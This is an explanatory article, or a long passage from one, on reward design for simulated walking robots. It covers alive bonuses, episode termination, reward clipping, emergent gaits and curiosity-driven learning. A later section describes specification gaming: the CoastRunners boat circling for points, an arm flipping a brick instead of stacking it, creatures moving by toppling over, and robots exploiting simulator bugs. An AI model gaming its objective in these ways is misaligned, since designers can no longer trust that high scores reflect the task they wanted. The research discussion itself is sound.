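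Reda and colleagues concluded that the bonus was necessary on Walker2D, but it isn't necessary everywhere. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained MuJoCo's Humanoid, two-legged walker and one-legged hopper without it. All three learned to move, and one of the algorithms was TD3, which Reda and colleagues had also used. PyBullet's extra penalties may explain the difference. If an untrained Walker2D loses more through penalties than it gains through speed, it scores higher by falling unless there is a bonus. This is only a guess, since the studies also used different simulators.

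Other reward terms can act like the alive bonus and cause the same failures. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) trains a legged robot to follow a commanded speed over difficult ground. On stepping stones and balance beams, a policy trained from scratch tended to stop in front of the obstacle and never cross it. The reward for speed was exp(−error²/σ²), which is almost flat when the error is large. For example, with σ = 0.5 and a command of 1 metre per second, standing still earns 0.02, moving at 0.1 metres per second earns 0.04, and moving at the commanded speed earns 1. A cautious first step therefore gains little and risks a fall that ends the episode. The reward for an upright body gave up to 1.1 per step, before weighting, whether or not the robot moved. The researchers added a bonus for any forward speed within a band around the command.

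Diving also appears in *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a simulated humanoid had to reach a target. It lunged at the target at full speed and collapsed on arrival. Increasing the neural network from 4 layers to 32 raised the share of attempts that reached the target from below 40% to 100%, but the time spent at the target stayed negligible at every depth. When the researchers changed the objective to count time spent at the target, the humanoid slowed down as it approached and kept its balance.

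The original objective did much less harm to the Ant, a low four-legged figure. The Ant also rushed at the target and overshot it, but then turned back and spent more than 800 of 1,000 steps at the target. Rushing is a problem mainly for a body that cannot recover afterwards.

### When falling is the cheapest option

A robot can learn to fall on purpose if its reward is made up mostly of penalties. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1. Without discounting, a robot that falls at step 20 has a return of −20, and one that lasts all 1,000 steps has −1,000, so a fall penalty corrects this only if it exceeds 980. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of about 100 is enough, which matches the equivalence between bonus and penalty. An alive bonus above 1 also works, because every further step then adds to the return.

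This can happen even when the finished policy would earn a positive reward. Suppose a good gait earns 1 per step for speed and loses 0.3 for effort, for a total of +0.7. An untrained robot thrashing on the spot makes the same effort without getting anywhere, so each of its steps is worth −0.3. It scores better the sooner it falls, and may learn to fall quickly before it has taken a useful step. *HuMBLE* (2026), on learning locomotion from human motion, includes a constant survival reward to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive.

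*On Reward Function for Survival* (Yoshida, 2016) sets the reward for each step to the logarithm of the chance of surviving it, so a 99% chance gives a reward of −0.01 and a 50% chance gives −0.69. The rewards for an attempt add up to the logarithm of the chance of surviving all of it, because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities. Yoshida tested this on a three-by-three grid with food to find. To use it for a walking robot, a designer would first have to estimate how likely a fall is from each state.

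Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, used plots to show that termination can both remove and create bad solutions. Their main test was a pendulum that has to balance pointing upwards. The penalty at each step is the square of the pendulum's angle from vertical plus the square of the torque. The policy is a single number θ, and the torque is θ times the angle. With only one number to vary, they could plot the average penalty for every policy within a range.

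Without termination, the plot has two low points. Near θ = −0.1, the policy pushes the pendulum back towards vertical, which is the best solution. Near θ = 0, it applies no torque and lets the pendulum hang. Hämäläinen and colleagues compare this to a humanoid that rests on the ground to save effort, and they note that penalising effort too heavily easily leads to this behaviour.

They then ended each episode once the pendulum had tilted more than 2 radians (about 115 degrees), so it could no longer reach the hanging position. But a new low point appeared at θ = 0.5, where the policy pushes the pendulum away from vertical to end the episode before the costs add up. An alive bonus or a termination penalty counteracts this.

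As a default, Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest combining termination with rewards that can't be negative, which leaves no bonus or penalty to tune. They replace the two costs with exp(−angle²) + exp(−torque²), which equals 2 when the pendulum balances upright with no torque. A pendulum that hangs down with no torque still earns 1 per step, so termination is needed to rule that solution out. Rewards of this form also slowed the search for good movements in some of their tests.

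The researchers repeated the plots for a simulated humanoid whose episodes ended when anything but its feet touched the ground, and termination again removed local optima. This evidence is weaker because each plot shows only a flat slice through a space of more than two million policy parameters.

*MIMIC-MJX* (2025), on simulated animals, uses the recommended combination. The reward is 1 at the target speed and falls linearly to 0 at a standstill and at twice the target. An episode ends if the torso drops below 3 centimetres or tilts more than 60 degrees. There is no alive bonus, so standing still earns nothing. A dive faster than twice the target speed also earns nothing.

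### What termination does for learning

An alive bonus works because a fall ends the episode. If the episode and the bonus both continue after a fall, every policy collects the same total bonus. With the figures Sun and colleagues used, that total would be 1,000 for the hopper and the walker and 5,000 for Humanoid. They therefore removed the bonus during training so that they could compare episodes that ended at a fall with episodes that didn't.

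When episodes ended at a fall, TD3 and a variant that also takes the last few steps as input both learned to move all three figures, and the variant learned faster. Without this termination, neither algorithm succeeded on any figure. The best policy never falls, so ending episodes at a fall does not change which policy is best, but it spares the learner from exploring everything a body can do on the ground.

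Sun and colleagues also proved a version of this for a simplified world with a finite number of states, no chance events, and no way to get up after a fall. They measured learning by regret, the total reward lost in comparison with the best policy. If |S| is the number of states and |F| the number of fallen ones, termination can reduce the worst-case regret by a factor of at least

|S| / (|S| − |F| + 1)

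With 900 fallen states out of 1,000, that factor is about 10. Since many real robots can get up, the proof doesn't apply to them directly.

A robot whose episodes end at every fall gets little practice outside states near its starting pose. Sun and colleagues consider this the main difficulty of training with termination and designed a variant of TD3 to address it. Reda and colleagues measured a related weakness by varying the starting pose. Walker2D policies trained from nearly the same pose every time scored 2,459 when tested from that pose. They scored 644 when each joint could start anywhere within 30% of its range, and 10 with the full range. Policies trained with the 30% range scored 2,359 when tested with that range.

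Programs also need to distinguish a fall from the end of the allotted time. Suppose a robot is walking steadily when its 1,000 steps run out. With a bonus of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, its future bonuses alone are worth about 100. A program that treats the time limit as a fall records the value of that future as 0, so the critic learns to undervalue steady walking. Using the critic's estimate for the state in which time ran out corrects this. Reda and colleagues found that this improved results significantly, particularly for the Ant and the HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more often than robots that fall easily.

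### Clipping at zero, and episodes that continue after a fall

Designers can also stop a robot from falling on purpose by adding up all the reward terms for each step and replacing any negative total with zero. legged_gym, ETH Zurich's 2021 training code for walking robots, has a setting that does this to avoid problems with early termination. In the example where every step has a reward of −1, falling at step 20 and lasting 1,000 steps now both return 0. This removes the advantage of falling, but the robot gets no reward for staying up until it finds steps with a positive total.

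Clipping also hides differences between bad steps. A total of −0.1 and a total of −5 both become 0, so a robot whose penalties far exceed its rewards gains nothing by reducing the penalties a little. If nearly every early step has a negative total, nearly every early reward becomes 0, and the learner again has little information about which actions are better.

Clipping can even favour violent movement. Suppose one robot makes a violent push, for a total reward of −10 on that step, and then coasts for nine steps at +1 each, while another moves smoothly and earns 0.5 on all ten. The smooth robot has the higher return without clipping, 5 against −1, but clipping negative totals to zero raises the violent robot's return to 9 because it removes most of the penalty for the push.

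The DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of MuJoCo tasks that Tassa and colleagues released in 2018, avoids the problem by not ending episodes at a fall. Every episode in its walking tasks lasts 1,000 steps, and every reward lies between 0 and 1. For the suite's two-legged walker, the reward is

reward = posture × (1 + 5 × speed score) / 6

Torso height makes up three-quarters of the posture score, and how upright the torso is makes up the other quarter. The speed score is 0 at a standstill and 1 at the target speed. Over an episode, lying flat earns about 20, standing still 167 and walking at the target speed 1,000.

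The walker gains nothing by falling early, because the episode continues and each time step on the ground earns less than one on its feet. The incentive to stand still is also weaker than under a large alive bonus, because standing earns a sixth of what walking does, compared with five-sixths in the invented example with b = 5.

The drawback is that the learner spends much of its early training on the ground. Getting up was difficult even for the G1, which needed an upward force during training. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, the figures that failed without termination had no posture reward to guide them back to their feet, so their failure is weak evidence about rewards like the Control Suite's.

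### How the fall threshold affects the choice of robot

Some researchers search for good robot bodies as well as good policies, training a policy for each candidate body and keeping the bodies that score best. Qiu, Yang and Cygan (2026), in *Reset Dependence Is Embodied*, tested whether the definition of a fall affects which bodies score best. They took 100 simulated bodies from an earlier evolutionary search and trained each to walk forward on flat ground under three rules. The first ended an episode when the torso dropped below 50% of its starting height, the second ended it below 20%, and the third never ended an episode because of a fall. They trained each body three times under each rule, which produced 900 policies. The reward was forward speed minus a small effort penalty, with no alive bonus, and they scored every policy using the 20% threshold.

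The 50% threshold changed the ranking of bodies far more than random variation between runs would have. The rankings from training with and without the threshold had a correlation of 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order. Random variation alone would have given a correlation of about 0.89. The two rankings shared only 10 of their top 20 bodies, compared with about 16 if random variation were the only difference.

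The effect also depended on where the bodies had evolved. The table gives the average reward per step, which is close to the speed in metres per second.

| Bodies evolved for | No threshold | 20% threshold | 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on flat ground | 1.45 | 2.43 | 1.84 |
| Walking on rough ground | 2.00 | 2.30 | 1.47 |
| Pushing a box over rough ground | 2.09 | 2.65 | 2.32 |

Without a threshold, bodies that evolved on flat ground lost on average 45% of the reward they had earned with the 20% threshold, while bodies that evolved on rough ground lost 16%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution on rough ground had already selected bodies that could cope with awkward positions.

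Most of these bodies learned to move when trained without termination, unlike the figures in the experiments by Sun and colleagues. Many are low and have several limbs, and shorter bodies tended to lose less when the threshold was removed. Some probably learned to travel close to the floor. Twelve of the 41 flat-ground bodies walked after training with the 20% threshold but covered less than a metre after training without one. When the researchers scored the same policies without ending episodes at a fall, all 12 covered at least a metre, and 5 covered at least 5 metres.

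Part of the disagreement between rankings comes from thresholds that did not work as intended. For the 28 shortest bodies, the 20% threshold was lower than the torso of a robot lying on the floor, so it almost never took effect. The 50% threshold took effect too easily, because every episode began with a short drop, and the policies for 11 bodies had episodes averaging less than half a second. Leaving out either group raises the correlation only to about 0.25. Also leaving out every body with even one such short run raises it to 0.45, still well below the 0.90 expected from chance variation among the remaining bodies.

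Standard benchmarks differ on this setting too. As a share of starting height, Gymnasium's lower height limit is about 27% for Ant, 56% for Hopper, 64% for Walker and 71% for Humanoid. Ant's limit of 0.2 metres is less than the radius of its torso, so an Ant lying on the floor does not count as fallen.

The result may not hold for other robots. Qiu and colleagues ran a similar test on three sets of 30 humanoid bodies and could not separate the effect of the fall rule from random variation. They also tried ending episodes when the torso touched the ground, instead of at a set height. The sensitivity of a body's score to this rule correlated only weakly (0.19) with its sensitivity to the height threshold.

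## From 2015: skills that nobody specified

The search that produces dives and frozen poses can also produce useful movements that no designer described, which researchers call *emergent*. For example, jumping over hurdles is emergent if the reward is based on speed, posture and effort but not on jumping.

Four things contribute to such a jump. The reward is higher for getting past the hurdle than for stopping in front of it. The body determines whether a jump is possible and whether climbing would be easier. The surroundings supply the hurdle, without which jumping would only waste effort. Random exploration has to produce a first clumsy jump over the hurdle, which learning can then strengthen.

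### Obstacle courses with a simple reward

Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, changed the surroundings and kept the reward simple. They trained three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker that moves only in a vertical plane, a four-legged body, and a humanoid with 21 motorised joints. The walker's reward for each step was

reward = 10 × forward speed + 0.5 × uprightness − |height − 1.2| − 0.1 × (sum of squared motor commands)

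with a further 10 subtracted if the height fell below 0.3. Uprightness is the cosine of the torso's tilt, and height is the torso's height above the feet in metres. The four-legged body earned its forward speed plus 0.05 times its uprightness, minus a penalty for effort. The humanoid earned its forward speed up to a cap of usually 4 metres per second, plus an alive bonus of 0.02, minus small penalties for effort and for leaving the middle of the track.

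These rewards include posture but give it very little weight. For the walker and the four-legged body, tipping from vertical to horizontal lowers the reward by the same amount as slowing down by 0.05 metres per second. The humanoid's alive bonus equals the reward for moving 0.02 metres per second faster, compared with 4 metres per second in Gym's Humanoid task.

The program generated a new course for every episode, using hurdles, gaps, uneven ground, walls to walk around, and platforms to jump onto or pass under. The policy received the height of the ground ahead as part of its state. Across training runs, the walker reliably learned to jump over gaps and over hurdles nearly as tall as itself, and to crouch under platforms. The four-legged body learned to climb over some obstacles and walk around others.

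Crouching even reduces the part of the reward that depends on posture. The table shows the calculation for a walker at a low platform, leaving out effort.

| Behaviour | Speed term | Upright term | Height term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand in front of the platform | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Walk upright at 1 m/s, if there were room | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 10.5 |
| Pass under at 1 m/s, torso horizontal and 0.8 m high | 10 | 0 | −0.4 | 9.6 |

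Bending down reduces the reward by 0.9 per step, while stopping reduces it by 10. Weighting posture much more heavily could have prevented the skill from developing. If the weights on uprightness and height were 20 times larger, standing would earn 10 per step and crouching only 2.

A walker almost never clears a hurdle by chance if every hurdle is tall. Heess and colleagues tested whether the order of difficulty matters by training one walker on courses that mixed low and high hurdles, and another on courses where the hurdles grew taller along the track. The second walker improved faster in tests with both low and tall hurdles.

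Training on varied ground also made some policies more robust. Policies trained on hurdles often performed better than those trained on flat ground when the researchers changed the friction, slope, surface or motor strength without giving the policies that information. The researchers compared representative policies, though, so differences between training runs may explain part of the advantage.

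### Why training runs end in different gaits

The humanoid's results varied much more. Its learning depended on the termination rule, the reward, the algorithm, the exploration method and the network's starting weights. Heess and colleagues tried two termination rules. One ended an episode when the humanoid's head came within 0.9 metres of its feet, and the other when its head came within 1.1 metres of the ground. The second rule excludes crawling, whatever the reward.

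Even with identical settings, runs with different *seeds* produced different gaits. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, including the starting weights and the exploration noise. Suppose one humanoid happens to move forward early in training by dragging its left leg, while another hops. Once dragging works reliably, switching to alternating steps would at first cause more falls, so the first humanoid keeps dragging.

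Some gaits also differed in learning speed and final score, which Heess and colleagues took as a sign of local optima. They saw other gaits, which looked different but scored about equally well, as alternative solutions. A reward based on speed gives no advantage to one of these over another. The researchers obtained several humanoids with high scores and pleasing gaits for every terrain, but these were selected from more varied results, so a single impressive video is weak evidence of what the next training run will produce.

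### How an energy penalty selects a gait

When several gaits reach the same speed, a small extra term can decide between them. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, used a penalty for energy. They trained policies in simulation for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kilograms, with this reward:

reward = 20 × target speed − 20 × |forward speed − target speed| − 0.04 × motor power

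The reward also included small penalties for drifting sideways and turning. Motor power is the sum of torque times joint speed over the robot's 12 motors. The first term is an alive bonus, and its size makes the first two terms add up to exactly 20 × forward speed between a standstill and the target speed. Standing still therefore gets no reward from them, and each equal increase in speed adds the same reward. This includes the first slow step, which added almost nothing under the speed reward in *Light-Loco-Parkour*. In training, the A1 learned to stand still on little energy after about 500 of 15,000 rounds, and then began to move.

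Fu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three target speeds. They compared the results with a conventional controller that follows a gait chosen by hand and does not directly minimise energy.

| Target speed | Learned gait | Energy per metre, learned | Energy per metre, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk, one foot after another | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot, diagonal feet together | 41.2 | 77.2 |
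| 1.5 m/s | Bounce, all feet nearly together | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The real robot used the same sequences of footfalls. The reward does not specify a gait, and the researchers changed only the target speed and the bonus tied to it. If the energies are in joules, the trotting policy earned about 17 per step for speed and lost about 1.6 for energy. Such a small penalty can still determine the gait, because any gait that holds the target speed earns the same speed reward. The conventional controller also moves each leg through the air along a fixed path, so part of the energy saving comes from better leg swings rather than the choice of gait.

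Fu and colleagues also compared the robot with animals by its Froude number, which is speed squared divided by gravity times hip height. Animals of different sizes but similar build tend to use the same gait at the same Froude number. The robot's values of 0.059, 0.316 and 1.11 are close to those at which sheep change gait, 0.05, 0.30 and 1.10. But a Froude number depends only on speed and hip height, and the researchers chose the target speeds, so the striking evidence is the robot's use of a sheep-like gait at each speed rather than the match in numbers.

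The successful policies needed both the energy penalty and slightly bumpy ground. Without the penalty, every policy tapped its feet rapidly on the ground, which could burn out real motors. With the penalty but on perfectly flat ground, all ten runs ended in unnatural, unstable gaits. On rougher ground, the footfalls became irregular.

A designer who wants a particular gait cannot rely on this method to produce it. DeFazio, Hayamizu and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Policies Using Logical Rules*, specify the gait directly. For a trot, their program alternates between requiring that only one diagonal pair of feet be in the air and requiring that only the other pair be. Each time the robot meets the next condition, the program multiplies the ordinary walking reward for that step by 1,000. The robot could collect this bonus more often by stepping faster, so the program also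 enforces a minimum time between changes. The A1 learned six gaits this way, including two that the researchers describe as new.

### A search that keeps every kind of gait

A learner that keeps only its best gait can discard a slow gait that would have led to a better one. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) avoided this with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that stores the best gait of each type. Like the random search of Mania and colleagues, it scores whole attempts and does not use the policy-gradient update.

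Their robot had six legs and 18 motors, and 36 numbers defined a gait. The researchers classified gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Six feet with five values each give 15,625 cells. The program filled them as follows:

1. It generated 400 random gaits, simulated each for five seconds and measured how far the robot moved forward.
2. It stored each gait in the cell that matched its foot contacts, unless a faster gait already occupied that cell.
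3. It picked a stored gait at random, changed each of the 36 numbers with a chance of 5%, and simulated the result.
4. It stored the new gait if its cell was empty or held a slower one, and then repeated steps 3 and 4 up to 40 million times.

Changing a gait in one cell can produce a good gait in another, so slow gaits can serve as intermediate stages. After 20 million simulations, the program had filled about 13,000 cells, and its fastest gait moved at 0.40 metres per second. The same number of purely random gaits filled about 8,600 cells and reached 0.21 metres per second.

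One cell was for a gait in which no foot ever touched the ground. The team thought this was impossible, but the program filled that cell too, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes. The simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. The measurement ignored the first few tenths of a second, so foot contact before the flip did not count.

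The score had no term for posture, so the robot lost no points for flipping over. Still, the researchers had asked for a gait without foot contact by including that cell, and the search only determined how the robot would achieve it. If they had wanted the robot's back to stay on top, the same gait would have counted as specification gaming.

The stored variety of gaits proved useful on a real, damaged robot. When the robot was missing one leg, its standard gait slowed to 0.04 metres per second. It tried promising gaits from the map and settled on ones that reached 0.21 metres per second, typically after about a minute of testing. The useful gaits came from cells where the missing leg would hardly have touched the ground.

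### Balancing without a reward for posture

Fu and colleagues included no reward term for staying upright, but they ended an episode if the body pitched by more than about 11 degrees or rolled by more than about 23. Posture can therefore still affect training when it is left out of the reward. Rewards that don't specify a movement test more directly whether a robot will learn to stay up.

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, reward a program for reaching familiar states. During each episode, the program fits a model p to the states it has visited so far, and the reward for the next state is log p(state). With a single measurement x and a bell curve as the model, this is

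reward = −(x − mean)² / (2 × SD²) − log(SD × √(2π))

where SD is the standard deviation. Common measurements score well, and so do measurements that vary little.

An invented example with torso tilt as the only measurement shows how this can favour standing. A robot that sways around vertical with a standard deviation of 5 degrees receives a reward of about −3.0 per step. If it falls flat after 100 steps, its first step on the ground earns about −165, because a tilt of 90 degrees is 18 standard deviations from the average tilt it has experienced. The reward rises as lying down becomes familiar, but after 900 steps on the ground it is still only about −4.3, because the early upright steps keep the model's spread wide.

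This example favours standing only because the designer started the robot upright, which made upright the "familiar" pose. A robot that began the episode on the ground and stayed there, shifting by about 1 degree, would earn about −1.4 per step, more than the standing robot.

The surroundings also have to disturb the robot. If nothing happens unless the robot acts, doing nothing is already predictable, and the program has little to learn. Berseth and colleagues therefore tested a simulated humanoid while it slid towards a cliff, while it was on a small platform moving backwards at 1 metre per second, and while random forces and thrown objects disturbed it. *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* (2020) reports that the humanoid braced itself at the cliff edge, which greatly reduced its falls, and jumped forward on the moving platform. A humanoid rewarded for novelty jumped off the cliff and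 rolled around on the platform.

Yet rewarding novelty can also lead a robot to balance. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated OP3, a humanoid with 20 joints, using curiosity as the only reward. A second network predicted what the robot would sense after each action, and the reward grew with the prediction error. Over 100,000 episodes, the robot learned at various times to walk upright, balance on one foot, sit down safely and catch itself after leaping backwards.

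Falling presumably stops being rewarding once the network can predict it, whereas standing leaves many more movements to try. Ending the episode at a fall could add to this effect, because a prediction error is never negative and curiosity therefore also acts as an alive bonus. Berseth's tests of a novelty-seeking humanoid used a different body, algorithm and surroundings, and any of these could explain why that humanoid sought out falls.

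A robot trained with a curiosity reward does not keep its skills. As it repeats a movement, the prediction improves, the reward shrinks, and the policy changes to a different behaviour. Groth and colleagues saved policies from different stages of training and used them to help a simulated arm learn to lift a cube. The arm learned about as fast as one trained with a hand-designed series of rewards. Groth and colleagues have not shown that reusing saved policies would produce a humanoid that stays upright whenever it needs to.

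Curiosity can also help when a robot is rewarded for a task. Herald Business describes an experiment from *Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration*, a 2026 *Science Advances* paper by Theodore Tinker and colleagues. A simulated robot resembling a truck-mounted crane learned to follow commands such as looking at or approaching a coloured object. After 60,000 rounds of training, robots rewarded only for completing commands succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 85.1% for those with a curiosity reward. The researchers added rewards for both surprising outcomes and varied movement, so surprise may not explain the whole gain. The result supports curiosity as a way to find rewarded actions, but it is not evidence about posture because the commands did not test balance.

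### What random noise can reach

Curiosity and familiarity change which movements a program strengthens, but the program must first produce those movements. In the usual method, it draws fresh noise for every action, and most of this noise cancels out over a whole movement.

Suppose a leg needs a total push of at least 30 to take a useful step, and it receives 50 random pushes in one second, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the pushes are independent, their total has a standard deviation of √50, or about 7. If the program draws one push and holds it for the whole second, the total has a standard deviation of 50. An intermediate option is to make each push 0.9 times the previous one plus new random noise, scaled so that each push still has a standard deviation of 1.

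| Noise | Standard deviation of the total | Chance of reaching 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent at every step | 7 | about 1 in 90,000 |
| Each push 0.9 times the last, plus fresh noise | 28 | 14% |
| One push held for a second | 50 | 27% |

All three rows use pushes of the same typical size. Noise correlated in time moves the leg further because successive pushes tend to go the same way. In 2023, Eberhard and colleagues argued for exploring with this kind of noise.

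More correlation can make training worse. A balancing robot may withstand rapid jitter, which averages out before the torso tilts far, but a push lasting half a second can knock it over. It then spends more of its training falling and less practising near upright. Correlated noise also complicates the policy-gradient update, which uses the probability of each action. That probability depends only on the state when the noise is independent, but it also depends on earlier noise when the noise is correlated.

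Correlation in time also doesn't coordinate the joints, so a knee and a hip can each make a large movement and still get in each other's way. Cully and colleagues avoided much of this problem by randomising the settings of a rhythmic gait instead of individual motor commands. Each random draw produced five seconds of repeated, coordinated motion. This helps explain how purely random gaits could reach 0.21 metres per second in simulation, compared with 0.24 for a standard hand-designed gait on the real robot.

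### How much the designers built in

These skills were "discovered from scratch" only in a narrow sense. Heess and colleagues supplied no recordings of jumping, and Fu and colleagues supplied no sequence of footfalls, but in each case the designers had already made the search much easier.

Cully and colleagues built the rhythm of walking into the controller. Every joint followed a signal that repeated once a second, and the program could change only the signal's size, timing and shape. A fixed rule also kept the lower part of each leg vertical, which reduced 18 motors to 12 independent movements. The real robot's minute of testing relied on the map built from 40 million simulated attempts. In simulations of a robot with a missing leg, the full method reached 0.31 metres per second after 150 trials, while a policy-gradient search without the map reached 0.06.

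The A1's policy also had limited control over its motors. It could shift each joint's target angle by at most 9 or 23 degrees from a standing pose, depending on the joint, so even its random movements stayed close to standing. Training used 1.5 billion time steps, or about 174 days of continuous practice.

Heess and colleagues gave their policies a map of the ground ahead, so the policies did not have to learn to recognise hurdles from camera images. They also split the network into one part for controlling the body and one for responding to the terrain, which made learning much faster. The policies had to discover jumping through training, but the designers provided a body that could jump, information about where to jump, and some hurdles low enough to clear by luck.

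The A1 needed more than the reward to learn to switch among all three gaits. When Fu and colleagues trained a single policy on randomly chosen target speeds, it learned to walk and trot but never to bounce. They then had a new policy imitate the three separately trained policies early in training, and gradually reduced the imitation until the new policy was learning from the reward alone. This policy changed gait smoothly as the target speed rose.

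## From 2016: high scores for the wrong movement

The six-legged robot that walked on its elbows did produce the gait its designers had requested, but many other learned movements earn high scores and are useless to the people who wrote the reward. In 2016, a program steering a boat in the video game CoastRunners received reward for hitting green blocks along the race course. Much like the circling bicycle, it learned to go round and round, hitting the same blocks. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article published by the AI company DeepMind, discusses this case and several others from a collection of about 60 examples of specification gaming.

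A robot can score highly for the wrong movement because the reward measures the wrong quantity, because the robot can reach a correctly measured goal by falling over, or because the simulator computes the physics wrongly.

### A brick that only had to be turned over

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. When they rewarded only a finished stack, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never produced one. They therefore added rewards for intermediate stages.

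| Stage reached | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| First brick held and moving closer to the second | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

The researchers reasoned that the brick could be 3 centimetres up only if the arm was holding it. But while they were still developing the reward, the arm learned to flip the brick over. They explain that the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick.

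Krakovna and colleagues give a different account, in which the reward was for the height of the brick's bottom face, as a stand-in for stacking. The two accounts agree on the geometry if the wrong reference point was on the bottom face, which is a full brick's height above the table when the brick lies upside down. But they suggest different lessons, because a wrong reference point is a programming mistake that measuring from the brick's centre would correct, while an incomplete description of stacking is harder to fix. Krakovna and colleagues would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the two bricks to line up, and they point out that a designer can easily forget one such condition.

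Popov and colleagues encountered two other failures. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, it held the brick and never stacked it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward.

The weights in the table show how that can happen. Holding the brick just above the second one earns up to 0.5 per step, and a finished stack earns 1. If the arm lets go and the brick falls off, it earns little until it has picked the brick up again. If we ignore the chance to try again, letting go is worthwhile on average only if at least half of the attempts succeed, and early attempts mostly fail. The reward ranks the behaviours correctly, since a finished stack earns the most, but the arm gets stuck in a local optimum, like a humanoid that stands still to keep a large alive bonus.

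With the full set of rewards, the researchers' final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. The researchers also trained the arm without the intermediate rewards it had exploited, rewarding only a finished stack. They started episodes at random points along a trained policy's successful runs, so the arm often began with the brick already in position and could finish a stack by chance. Every training run succeeded within a million steps. However, this method requires a person or program that can already do the task.

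### Speed from falling over

In 1994, Karl Sims published simulated creatures whose bodies and controllers evolved together. A program scored each creature, copied the best ones with random changes and repeated the process. For movement on land, the score was the creature's average speed over ten simulated seconds. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but the first creatures were tall and rigid and moved by falling over. Some added a somersault to keep moving.

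Height was so useful because a taller body travels further when it falls. When a rigid pole topples over its base, its centre of mass moves sideways by half the pole's length. Averaged over ten seconds, that is roughly 0.1 metres per second for a 2-metre pole and 1 metre per second for a 20-metre pole. Any random change that made a creature taller therefore raised its score, even if the creature had no working muscles. A diving humanoid also turns height into speed, but its fixed height limits how much speed it can gain this way.

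Sims solved the problem by letting each creature collapse before the test began. The simulation ran without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had sunk to a stable height, and then the program started measuring speed. This removed the energy stored in a tall body without favouring any posture. A reward for staying upright would have been worse, because it would also have penalised crawling, which Sims was happy to accept.

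Peter Krcah had less luck when he bred creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced some real jumpers, about 15 centimetres tall, that rose about 7 centimetres off the ground. It also produced tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then scored the creatures by how high their lowest block rose, because a motionless tower would score nothing. Some scores improved nearly tenfold, but when he watched the creatures, he saw that they were falling rather than jumping. They had a heavy head on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, so that the foot swung high into the air.

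### Faults in the simulator

Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, as a 2019 video by the YouTube channel Code Bullet shows. They attribute this to a bug in the simulator but give no details of the bug or any fix.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a similar case. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots built from small cubes, or cells. To save computing time, their simulator advanced in larger time steps when a robot had fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the steps so large that a robot's lowest cells could sink into the floor between steps. The simulator then pushed them out with a strong upward force. As this repeated, the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground, using energy that the simulator had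 created in error. To prevent this, the researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

Sims encountered such faults too. Some of his creatures learned to knock two corners of their bodies together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. After he corrected the code, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

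A gait that depends on a fault of this kind should fail as soon as somebody tries it on a real robot, which makes the fault easier to notice than a badly chosen reward. Krakovna and colleagues are not reassured by this, because they think the underlying problem is the designer's wrong assumption about how the world works, often made without realising it. They give the example of a program that manages road traffic, whose designer might assume that the routing software has no security holes.

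### The reward and what the designer wants from it

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the reward that a program learns from and the *fitness* by which its designer judges the result. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) states the designer's problem as a formula:

best reward = the R for which the average of F(A(R)) is highest

Here R is a candidate reward, A(R) is the policy a learning procedure produces from R, and F is the fitness of that policy. For a grasping robot, R might combine closeness to the object, contact and height, while F is how reliably the trained robot picks the object up.

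In the formula, R need not resemble F. Singh and colleagues argued that the best reward for a learner may differ from the fitness, and searched for better rewards by trying every candidate in a range. In the Walker2D experiments of Reda and colleagues, the fitness was the score without the alive bonus. Policies trained with a bonus of 1 achieved higher fitness than policies trained on the fitness alone.

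The best reward also depends on A, the learning procedure. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), by Booth, Knox and colleagues, includes an observation study of experts writing rewards. The paper reports that experts tend to adjust a reward until it works with the algorithm they are using, and that the same reward may then work poorly with another algorithm. It calls this overfitting, the usual term for a solution that fits its test conditions too closely.

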